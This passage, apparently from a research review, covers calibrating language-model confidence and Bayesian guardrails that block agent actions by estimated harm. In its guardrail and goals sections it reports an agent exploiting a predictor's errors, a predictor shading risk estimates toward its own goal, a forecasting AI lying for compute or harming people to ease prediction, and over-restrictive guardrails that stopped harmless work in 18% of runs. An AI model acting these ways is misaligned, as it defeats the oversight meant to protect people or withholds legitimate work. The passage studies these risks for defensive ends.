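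Developers can also reward a model for abstaining during training. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns some value r in between, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

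*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward that gives full marks for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. A model could maximise this reward by never answering, so other parts of the training have to keep it answering. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined 55% of the questions in a factual test set, and its accuracy on the rest was 40%, compared with 22% before. It therefore answered about 18% of all the questions correctly and 27% wrongly. Before the training it rarely abstained, and answered up to 22% correctly and up to 78% wrongly. Losing a few correct answers to avoid many wrong ones is worthwhile where errors are serious, but a user who is told "I don't know" can't tell whether the model's best guess had a 5% or a 70% chance of being right.

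### Rewarding honest numbers

Damani and colleagues train the model to give a number with each answer and use a scoring rule to reward it. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

which is the usual point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, these become 0.75 and −0.25.

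If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. Under right-or-wrong grading, the average would be 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated. The p² term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward also encourages the model to choose that answer.

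Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, while an honest 60% would incur an average penalty of 0.24. Replacing the Brier score with the log score would also fail. Even with the reward for correctness, an honest 60% would score −0.07 on average, compared with zero for a deliberate error. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove their result for suitably scaled scoring rules with bounded penalties, and the log score's penalties are unbounded.

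They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using questions that require facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one and a third with neither, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. The table also gives averages over six other question sets that the model was not trained on.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
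|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Same model, token probabilities | 63.0% | 36% | 53.9% | 42% |
| Same model, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The scoring rule cut the calibration error on familiar questions from 37% to 3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the short analysis of its own uncertainty that the model wrote before giving a number. Without that analysis, the error was 9%. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 37% to 34%.

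The 21% error on unfamiliar questions is lower than the alternatives' but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so its confidences added up to more than one. The single confidence number also combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Like any scoring rule, the reward can't make confidence more accurate for claims that nobody checks.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

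A correct answer is a poor guide to how confident a model should have been, because it could have come from a lucky guess or from good evidence. Where a program can calculate the exact posterior, developers can instead train the model on the probabilities that the evidence supported.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a game about booking flights. A simulated traveller has fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a small program, the Bayesian Assistant, can update the probability of each one after every round. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

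The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 37% after one round and again after five, close to chance, while people improved from 39% to 47%. Fine-tuning one copy of Gemma on the travellers' real choices raised its score to 61%. Fine-tuning another copy on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations raised its score to 76%, even though many of those recommendations were wrong. An early recommendation reflects what the evidence supports at that point, whereas the real choice may depend on preferences the traveller hasn't yet revealed.

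The skill transferred to other tasks. Without further training, the copy that had imitated the Bayesian Assistant scored 66% on hotels and 73% on real products from a shopping site, compared with 37% and 54% for the original model. When real people played the traveller, models trained this way did better than the Bayesian Assistant. The Assistant's hypotheses were misspecified in this case because they assume that people always choose according to their stated preferences, and real people sometimes don't.

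These tests mostly measured recommendations, which could be right even if the probabilities behind them were poor. In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to read the probability of each preference from a model's internal activity. They then compared the results with the exact posterior.

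The Bayesian-trained Gemma chose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on real choices. Its internal probabilities were also closer to the posterior. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to the last, while the other copy gave 48% and 26%. Both copies were more decisive than the Assistant.

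The copy trained on real choices contained better information than its recommendations used. When Tsvilodub and colleagues fed its internal probabilities into the exact decision rule, the choices improved. This is direct evidence that there is a gap between what a model computes and what it reports, and that the choice of training signal can narrow it. But nobody has a Bayesian Assistant for open scientific or political questions. The experiments do not show whether training on small solvable problems would make a model's stated probabilities trustworthy on such questions.

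### What current models report

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, to answer 200 four-way multiple-choice questions and state a confidence. Someone who guesses blindly and always says 25% has a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. On questions that no model could be expected to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the better models usually stated 25%. This suggests that they can recognise plain ignorance, although the questions were easier to recognise as unanswerable than most real gaps in knowledge.

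More recent models can still be badly overconfident when they have to find evidence themselves. In the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. A regular user might learn to read 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol as something like 82%, but a new user would believe the stated figure.

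Open research problems are a harder test, because no training text contains the answers. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model then tried to resolve them over about three weeks. After excluding conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, they compared its forecasts with the results on the other 87.

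| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied about 54 successes, but it proved only nine new theorems. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. The selection may exaggerate its overconfidence, because choosing conjectures that look solvable to the model favors those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Its most common mistake was to treat a plausible plan for a proof as nearly a proof.

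The forecasts ranked a conjecture that the model resolved above one it did not about 71% of the time, so someone with a limited budget would do well to start with the conjectures that have the highest forecasts. But a rule that stops any action with more than a 1% risk requires accurate probabilities as well as a useful ranking.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

The Scientist AI design relies on averaging over intermediate statements, so its probabilities have to agree with one another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether current models already meet this requirement without special training. The test uses the law of total probability:

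P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where X is the event in question and z runs over the possible values of something unobserved.

In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives each source's track record. X is the closure, and z is whether one of the sources, the *Gazette*, is careful or careless. The model has to infer z from the track record, much as the Predictor would have to judge the technician who wrote the log entry. The correct probabilities are 0.258 for "careful" and 0.742 for "careless". The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted average, 0.307, is the correct answer when the model is asked directly for the probability of closure. The model answers each question in a separate conversation, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

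Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the weighted average in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Near zero, the scale magnifies differences that matter for safety, so a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered 95 items. Most items described sources, machine faults or claims made up of several parts. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used only words such as "usually".

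| Model | Average inconsistency | Persistent inconsistency | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
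| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly consistent on items about sources and machine faults when the items gave every number. They were least consistent on claims with several parts described only in words, where the average inconsistency was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Models that wrote longer chains of reasoning were no more consistent.

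The persistent inconsistency column separates contradictions from instability. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained after allowing for random variation between wordings. This figure gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average inconsistency. Gemini and GLM had the same average inconsistency, but most of GLM's came from answers that changed with the wording, which a user could reduce by asking several times and averaging the answers. Gemini's gaps tended to persist, and they differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. These estimates rest on only 83 cases, so they are very uncertain. The data for Grok, for example, are compatible with no persistent inconsistency.

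In every model, answers with larger inconsistencies tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average two to five times as far from the truth as answers with a gap below 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, because if the direct answer and the weighted average differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The check is still valuable because it works when nobody knows the correct answer and a scoring-rule reward is therefore unavailable.

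The weighted average came closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor to remove contradictions between the two, but with today's models, adding the intermediate step would correct some errors and introduce others.

An answer with little inconsistency can still be wrong. Among the most consistent answers, the average error ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, and 0.41 is about ten percentage points near 50%. Some of that error comes from disagreement about what "usually" means, but a predictor can also be consistent and wrong because it missed evidence. If it overlooked the technician's log entry, it would give a crack a probability of 0.33 and failure a probability of 0.37, which are consistent with each other. With the entry, the correct figures are 0.80 and 0.74. An objective that penalised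 only contradictions would penalise neither pair, so training also has to fit the probabilities to the data.

### "Unknown", epistemic caution and intervals

A system can report its probabilities to people by grouping them into a few answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that answers "true" when the probability is close enough to one, "false" when it is close enough to zero, and "unknown" otherwise. With limits of 5% and 95%, it answers "unknown" when asked whether the machine will fail tomorrow. It would give the same answer for a machine with a 6% probability of failing, although the foreman might treat the two machines very differently.

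They also define a property called epistemic caution, which concerns confidence that the posterior does not support. Let P be the exact posterior probability of a statement, Q the Predictor's estimate and ρ a chosen margin. The Predictor fails on a question if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a probability above 95% to a statement whose posterior is below 90%, or below 5% to one whose posterior is above 10%. It is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the questions it receives in use shrinks towards zero as training continues.

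A failure can occur only when Q and P differ by more than ρ/2. In their proof, Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior. The share of questions with a difference that large then goes to zero, and so does the share of failures. The result therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption. There is reason to doubt that a real network would converge so well, because GFlowNets can miss regions of the posterior and some networks cannot represent the right answer.

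Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the assumption, the result allows overconfidence on rare questions. Questions about unprecedented disasters are among these. What counts as a failure also depends on ρ. Estimating a risk at 1% when its posterior is 8% is a failure at ρ = 0.05 but not at ρ = 0.1. Caution is measured only against the posterior, so a Predictor that reproduced a badly mistaken posterior would still count as perfectly cautious.

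Limited computation adds its own uncertainty. Once the prior and the data are fixed, the posterior probability of failure is a definite number, even if nobody has computed it. The statement "the posterior probability of failure is below 0.4" is therefore true or false, and the Predictor can give it a probability like any other statement. It could also report an interval. If its estimates were never off by more than 0.05, an estimate of 0.37 would mean that the posterior lay between 0.32 and 0.42. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work, so nobody yet knows how wide the intervals should be.

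The foreman could easily misread such an interval. A range of 0.32 to 0.42 describes how accurately the system has done the calculation, not how well anyone understands the machine. Opening the casing would still move the forecast to 0.1 or 0.9. A more useful report would give him the 37%, explain that most of it comes from a one-in-three chance of a cracked shaft, and recommend an inspection.

Numbers are also harder to misunderstand than words. In Potash's test, the models' direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 log-odds when the items used numbers and 0.69 when they used words. The readers in that test were language models, but a foreman who hears that a machine "could well fail" also has to guess how likely that is.

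## Blocking actions by their estimated probability of harm

A guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. In the Bayesian version, a predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The outcome can depend heavily on which estimate the code uses.

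Suppose an AI agent running the engineer's factory proposes switching to a cheaper coolant, and "harm" means injuring a worker. The predictor has three hypotheses about the coolant.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of injury | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| It slowly damages the seals | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| It reacts with residue in the pipes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

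The last column adds up to 0.0966, the posterior predictive probability of an injury. The code could use this average, the estimate from the most probable hypothesis, or the highest estimate from any plausible hypothesis.

| Rule | Estimate | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | 0.001 | Allow | Allow |
| Average | 0.097 | Block | Allow |
| Worst plausible hypothesis | 0.9 | Block | Block |

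The right threshold depends on how much worse an injury is than needlessly rejecting a good coolant. If it is 19 times as bad, the expected losses balance at an injury probability of one in 20, or 0.05. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold drops to about one in a million. The factory would then have to reject the coolant even if it were certain that the "safe" hypothesis was true, because workers sometimes get hurt anyway.

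The average is the right number for minimising expected losses only if the posterior is accurate. If the network gave the pipe reaction a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the average would fall to 0.016, and the coolant would pass at a threshold of 0.05. The worst-case rule would still return 0.9 if a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 counts as plausible.

### A bound for independent data

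In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for an estimate that would be at least as high as the true probability of harm. In the formulas below, τ is a theory, a complete hypothesis about the process that generates the data, and τ* is the true theory. D is the observations so far, x is the proposed action and its context, and H = 1 means that harm occurs.

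Their rule for independent data picks a "cautious" theory, τ̃, which has the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

For the coolant, this is the pipe reaction, with a product of 0.09. They prove that after enough observations,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

The true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate. The proof relies on the true theory's posterior approaching one when the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. Eventually, then, no rival has a higher posterior. By definition, the cautious theory's product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no larger, its probability of harm can't be smaller.

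Before that point the rule can fail. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 0.9 and gives harm a probability of 0.2, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and gives harm a probability of 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.09, so the rule picks the false theory and returns 0.2. The theorem guarantees that some number of observations is sufficient, but doesn't specify how large that number is.

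The proof also assumes that each theory predicts a different distribution of observations, so it doesn't cover the common case in which rival theories predict the same data. The three hypotheses may do so if nobody has tried the new coolant.

### A bound for dependent data

Assuming independent data is unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results that allow dependent data and theories with identical predictions. The true theory's posterior probability may then never approach one, but for any δ between zero and one, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior probability.

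To see why, suppose the true theory of a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, a rival gives it 0.9, and both have a prior of 0.5. Heads lowers the true theory's posterior to 0.36, and tails raises it to 0.83. The reciprocals are 2.8 and 1.2, and since heads and tails are equally likely, they average 2, the same as before the toss. In general, the expected reciprocal never rises. If the reciprocal had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, buying it like a share and selling at that price would make money on average, which is impossible if its expected value never rises. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior.

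It follows that the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ × P(τ*). This bound is often above 1, which makes it useless. For example, if the prior of the true theory is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the bound for the coolant is 0.09/0.005, or 18.

A better bound is the highest estimate of harm among only the credible theories. To select these, the program ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. For the coolant, the ratios of posterior to combined posterior are 1, 0.33 and 0.1. With α = 0.2, the program drops the pipe reaction and returns 0.02. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three theories and returns 0.9.

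If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the theories kept

The true theory stays in the set because its posterior stays above α and the combined posterior it is compared with never exceeds one. The highest estimate in the set therefore can't be lower than the true theory's.

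The theorem requires a finite or countable list of theories, exact posteriors, and a probability of harm from each theory. Above all, the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, so misspecification removes the guarantee. The choice of α depends on the size of that prior, which nobody knows. Under the prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of length, a true theory of 100 bits would have a prior of about 10^−30. For δ = 0.05, α would need to be below about 4 × 10^−32. A set that includes theories this improbable will probably contain one that predicts harm from almost any action.

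Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a full theory of the world would be too large to work with. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell one another about what could go wrong if they take a risk.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns how much reward each one gives. There were ten options, each described by ten random bits that the agent could see. An option's average reward was the number of positions where both its bits and a hidden ten-bit string had a 1, and each reward also included random noise. The 1,024 possible hidden strings were the theories, all with the same prior.

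If a payment exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the agent died. The researchers set the limit near the best option's typical average reward so that the agent's aim conflicted with its safety, as a company's pursuit of profit sometimes conflicts with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every option. They ran 10,000 episodes at various thresholds.

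| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| From the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Highest in the credible set, α near 1 | Few options blocked, frequent deaths |
| Highest in the credible set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
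| Highest in the credible set, α near 0 | Almost everything blocked, few deaths and little reward |
| From the cautious theory for independent data | About as restrictive as the credible set with α near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge of the risks did not keep the agent safe at a threshold of 0.1, because an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying. A large α also gave a false impression of safety, because the risk estimates were usually too high for the milder options but too low for options that were fatal half the time.

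The settings that let the agent work had little formal support. The true string has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and an α above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. The theorem therefore applies only when α is so small that the guardrail tends to block nearly everything.

The experiment also favours the average, because the researchers drew each hidden string from the distribution that the agent used as its prior. This makes the average calibrated over many episodes. A cautious rule is more useful when the prior or the posterior is wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

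### Pessimistic agents and their mentors

The worst-case rule grew out of earlier work on agents that choose their own actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined posterior probability reaches β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. With the three coolant hypotheses, the agent would leave out the pipe reaction at β = 0.85 but include it at β = 0.95.

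Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a fire in the control room. The agent's models include a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until there is a fire and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before a fire can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its initial value, c. If β is close enough to one, the twin remains among the models the agent considers, so any plan that starts a fire has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then does something else or asks a mentor, who may be a human, to choose.

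The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true model. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, for example, β = 0.9999 gives 90% and β = 0.99999 gives 99%. Designers don't need to define the event or even think of it, as long as a program in the agent's class of models could detect it. This is a real advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes.

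The drawback is that the theorem doesn't distinguish bad novelties from good ones, such as the first use of a better coolant. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything its mentor would never do, but it can still improve on the mentor within those limits. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the better one. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the agent asks for help less and less often.

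The mentor also helps with the unknown prior. If a mentor acts for a long time before the agent takes over, the posterior from that period becomes the agent's prior, which may give the true model substantial probability. The 2024 paper mentions a mentor as a plausible remedy for its guardrail's excessive caution. In both papers, however, the calculations are feasible only for simple sets of models.

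### False alarms

A worst-case guardrail becomes more restrictive with each added theory. Suppose each theory wrongly predicts serious harm from 1% of harmless actions, and these errors are independent. The guardrail will block about 10% of harmless actions with ten theories and about 63% with 100.

The rule that Bengio proposed in February 2024 blocks an action if the product of posterior and harm probability exceeds the threshold for any single hypothesis. Its decisions can therefore depend on how finely the hypotheses are divided. The pipe reaction has a product of 0.09, so at a threshold of 0.05 the rule blocks the coolant. But if the predictor treats the reaction as ten hypotheses, one for each kind of residue, each has a posterior of 0.01 and a product of 0.009, and the rule allows the coolant. The credible set with α = 0.05 would also exclude the reaction if it were split this way.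 The average probability of harm stays at 0.0966 however the hypotheses are divided.

The 2026 safety case uses the Predictor's overall estimate, which is meant to approximate this average, and measures how much an answer adds to the risk. Bengio and colleagues compare the log-odds of harm if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it:

increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

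where logit p means the log-odds of p. If the increase reaches a chosen limit, the system withholds the answer. The same calculation for the coolant, with a risk of 0.001 if the factory keeps the old one, gives an increase of 4.7. Measuring the increase avoids blaming an action for accidents that would have happened anyway. Because the increase is in log-odds, the rule is also strict about small rises in the risk of rare harms.

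This rule assumes that doing nothing is safe. A system that controls a cooling pump could cause an accident by withholding a command. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and a conservative default action.

No one has yet measured how often a Bayesian guardrail would interrupt useful work outside the bandit experiment, because LawZero has not published a trained Predictor. Results from other kinds of guardrail give some idea of how often this might happen. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes 15 guardrails for a coding agent, learned from records of its abnormal behaviour. Three reviewers examined 300 runs on 100 tasks and found that in 55 runs (18%), the agent failed to complete harmless work because a guardrail intervened. Often the agent gave up on work it could have continued safely.

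A guardrail can reduce this loss by explaining why it blocked an action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a language model reads the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action. The model gives labels rather than probabilities, but a Bayesian guardrail could use the same procedure. In the coolant example, it could report that nearly all the risk comes from a possible reaction in the pipes, and the agent could propose testing a sample of the residue first.

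False alarms affect safety as well as convenience. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) discuss the "safety tax", the loss of performance or other disadvantage that comes with making a system safe. The higher this tax is, the stronger the incentive for companies to go without the protection.

### Finding the hypothesis that predicts harm

A program can check three hypotheses one by one, but if there are astronomically many, it has to search for the dangerous ones every time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues write that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

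Bengio suggests assuming that the harm has occurred and sampling explanations for it. In the coolant example, this raises the probability of the pipe reaction from 10% to 93%, so almost every sample would include it. The method also helps find less likely theories. Suppose a theory has a posterior of one in a million and predicts harm with a probability of 0.9, while all the other theories together put the risk at 0.001. Ordinary sampling would produce the theory about once in a million draws, while sampling conditional on harm would produce it about once in 1,100.

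The sampler is itself a neural network and can miss theories, as GFlowNets sometimes do. Bengio considers this much more serious than including false theories, which make the guardrail needlessly cautious but don't hide a danger. To reduce omissions, he proposes translating human theories into the system's own language and ensuring that it considers them all. If a person could have predicted the harm from a published theory that fits the data, the system should then be able to do so too. This would be a valuable safeguard against familiar dangers, but not against those that nobody has thought of.

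A search for a plausible hypothesis that predicts too much harm may miss one that exists. The computer scientist David Dalrymple, a collaborator of Bengio, has proposed training a network to construct a mathematical proof that there is no such hypothesis. Such a proof would remove the uncertainty about whether the search missed one, but not about whether the list of hypotheses includes the true one.

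### Harm from several actions together

Some actions are dangerous only in combination. Closing either of two valves may be harmless while the other is open, but closing both could burst a pipe. A guardrail that checks each command separately would allow both. The 2024 and 2026 designs can include past actions in the context, so a good predictor should assign the second command a high probability of harm. This fails if another agent closed the first valve and the guardrail has no record of it. Bengio and colleagues leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to future work.

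Small risks can also add up, even when no single action stands out. Suppose the system blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by more than 0.1, and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.09. The system would release all 100, and if the increases add up, the probability of the disaster would rise from 0.01% to about 45%.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the added risk from the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. Their safety argument assumes that the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, stays within this limit. They state that this is an additional assumption, which does not follow from checking each answer. A developer could try to satisfy it by capping the system's total risk and counting each answer's contribution toward the cap. A system that answers many questions would then need very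 strict limits on each answer, or would have to stop answering once it reached the cap.

### Who defines harm

In the mathematics, harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, and people must specify the event. Bengio would describe the harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The system would then consider all plausible interpretations of that description in light of human culture. He advises against teaching the concept through labelled examples, since a network could fit the examples without learning the concept.

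Suppose the rule for the factory is "do not seriously harm workers", and the agent proposes a new shift pattern that will leave many of them tired. If the system assigns a probability of 0.2 to the interpretation that chronic fatigue is serious harm, the average risk is at least 0.2 × the probability of chronic fatigue. Averaging over interpretations is better than silently choosing one. Under a worst-case rule, however, the action would have to satisfy the strictest plausible interpretation. For a broad rule such as "do not harm society", some plausible interpretation may forbid nearly any important decision.

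In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how to define harm as an important and very difficult normative question, and do not try to answer it. They add that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis and is never a goal for training the Predictor. This removes one source of optimisation pressure on the definition, but the guardrail will still allow any kind of harm that the definition omits.

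Even a good definition of harm may not match the data. The 2024 paper considers two theories that differ only in what they count as harm. Under the first, H = 1 when a worker is hurt, and under the second, H = 1 when the accident log records an injury. As long as the log is accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so data cannot change the odds between them. If the log misses an injury, the record fits the second theory better, and the first theory, which people intended, loses probability.

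Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the credible set will very probably contain both theories until the log first fails. If the intended theory counts interference with the log as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to interfere. This protection depends on preventing the first failure, and a fault that nobody caused could still mislead the system.

### A guardrail as capable as the agent

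A guardrail can't block a danger it fails to predict. If the agent models chemistry better than the predictor does, it may propose a coolant whose effects the predictor can't work out. Bengio and colleagues list the related open question of how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit the predictor's errors. Even without intending to deceive, an agent that searches for profitable actions will tend to end up with some whose risk the guardrail has underestimated, because the guardrail rejects those it rates as too risky.

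Bengio replied in 2024 by suggesting that the same posterior be used both to propose actions and to check them. If the network has missed a theory, that theory is missing from both tasks, so the agent can't use it to plan a harm that the guardrail would fail to detect. This is a good answer for an agent built from the same predictor, though such an agent could still cause the harm by accident.

The reply doesn't apply to a guardrail for another company's model, which is LawZero's more immediate aim. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the group wants to build a tool it can attach to existing models. Those models may contain information the guardrail lacks, and their developers may improve them faster than the guardrail improves. A predictor that tracks its own uncertainty could block actions whose effects it can't predict, but the factory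 would then lose most of the benefit of a more capable agent.

If the agent and the guardrail share a posterior, they are likely to fail together, because a theory missing from one is missing from the other. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures are perfectly correlated. Sharing a posterior is closer to the second case. A separately trained guardrail would be more likely to catch the agent's honest mistakes, but it would have to keep up with the agent.

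## Whether a trained predictor could have goals of its own

A guardrail's risk estimates will sometimes be wrong. Accidental errors affect harmless and dangerous actions alike, and a stricter threshold gives some protection against them. But a Predictor with a goal of its own could underestimate the risk of only the actions that served that goal, and answer every other question correctly.

Bengio compares the system he wants to a climate model, whose output doesn't depend on whether people will respond to it sensibly. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the same would be true of an AI trained only to explain past data. He contrasted it with an AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions. Such a system could improve its score by lying to people to get more computing power, or by making the world simpler, since a world where everyone was dead would be much easier to predict.

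In the Scientist AI design, training uses a fixed set of past data, and each question has one correct answer, the posterior probability. A network that gave all the correct answers could not choose answers for their effects. But no real network will learn them all exactly, and two networks with the same average error can make very different mistakes.

### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the actions available to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no way to affect the world. The researchers expect that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only output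 probabilities. They restrict both goals and affordances because each is a matter of degree, so either restriction might be incomplete.

By their definition, a system has a goal if it favours one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes the two. A chess program, for example, favours winning. A classifier trained with the log score has no such preference, but one trained to give double weight to one class favours that class.

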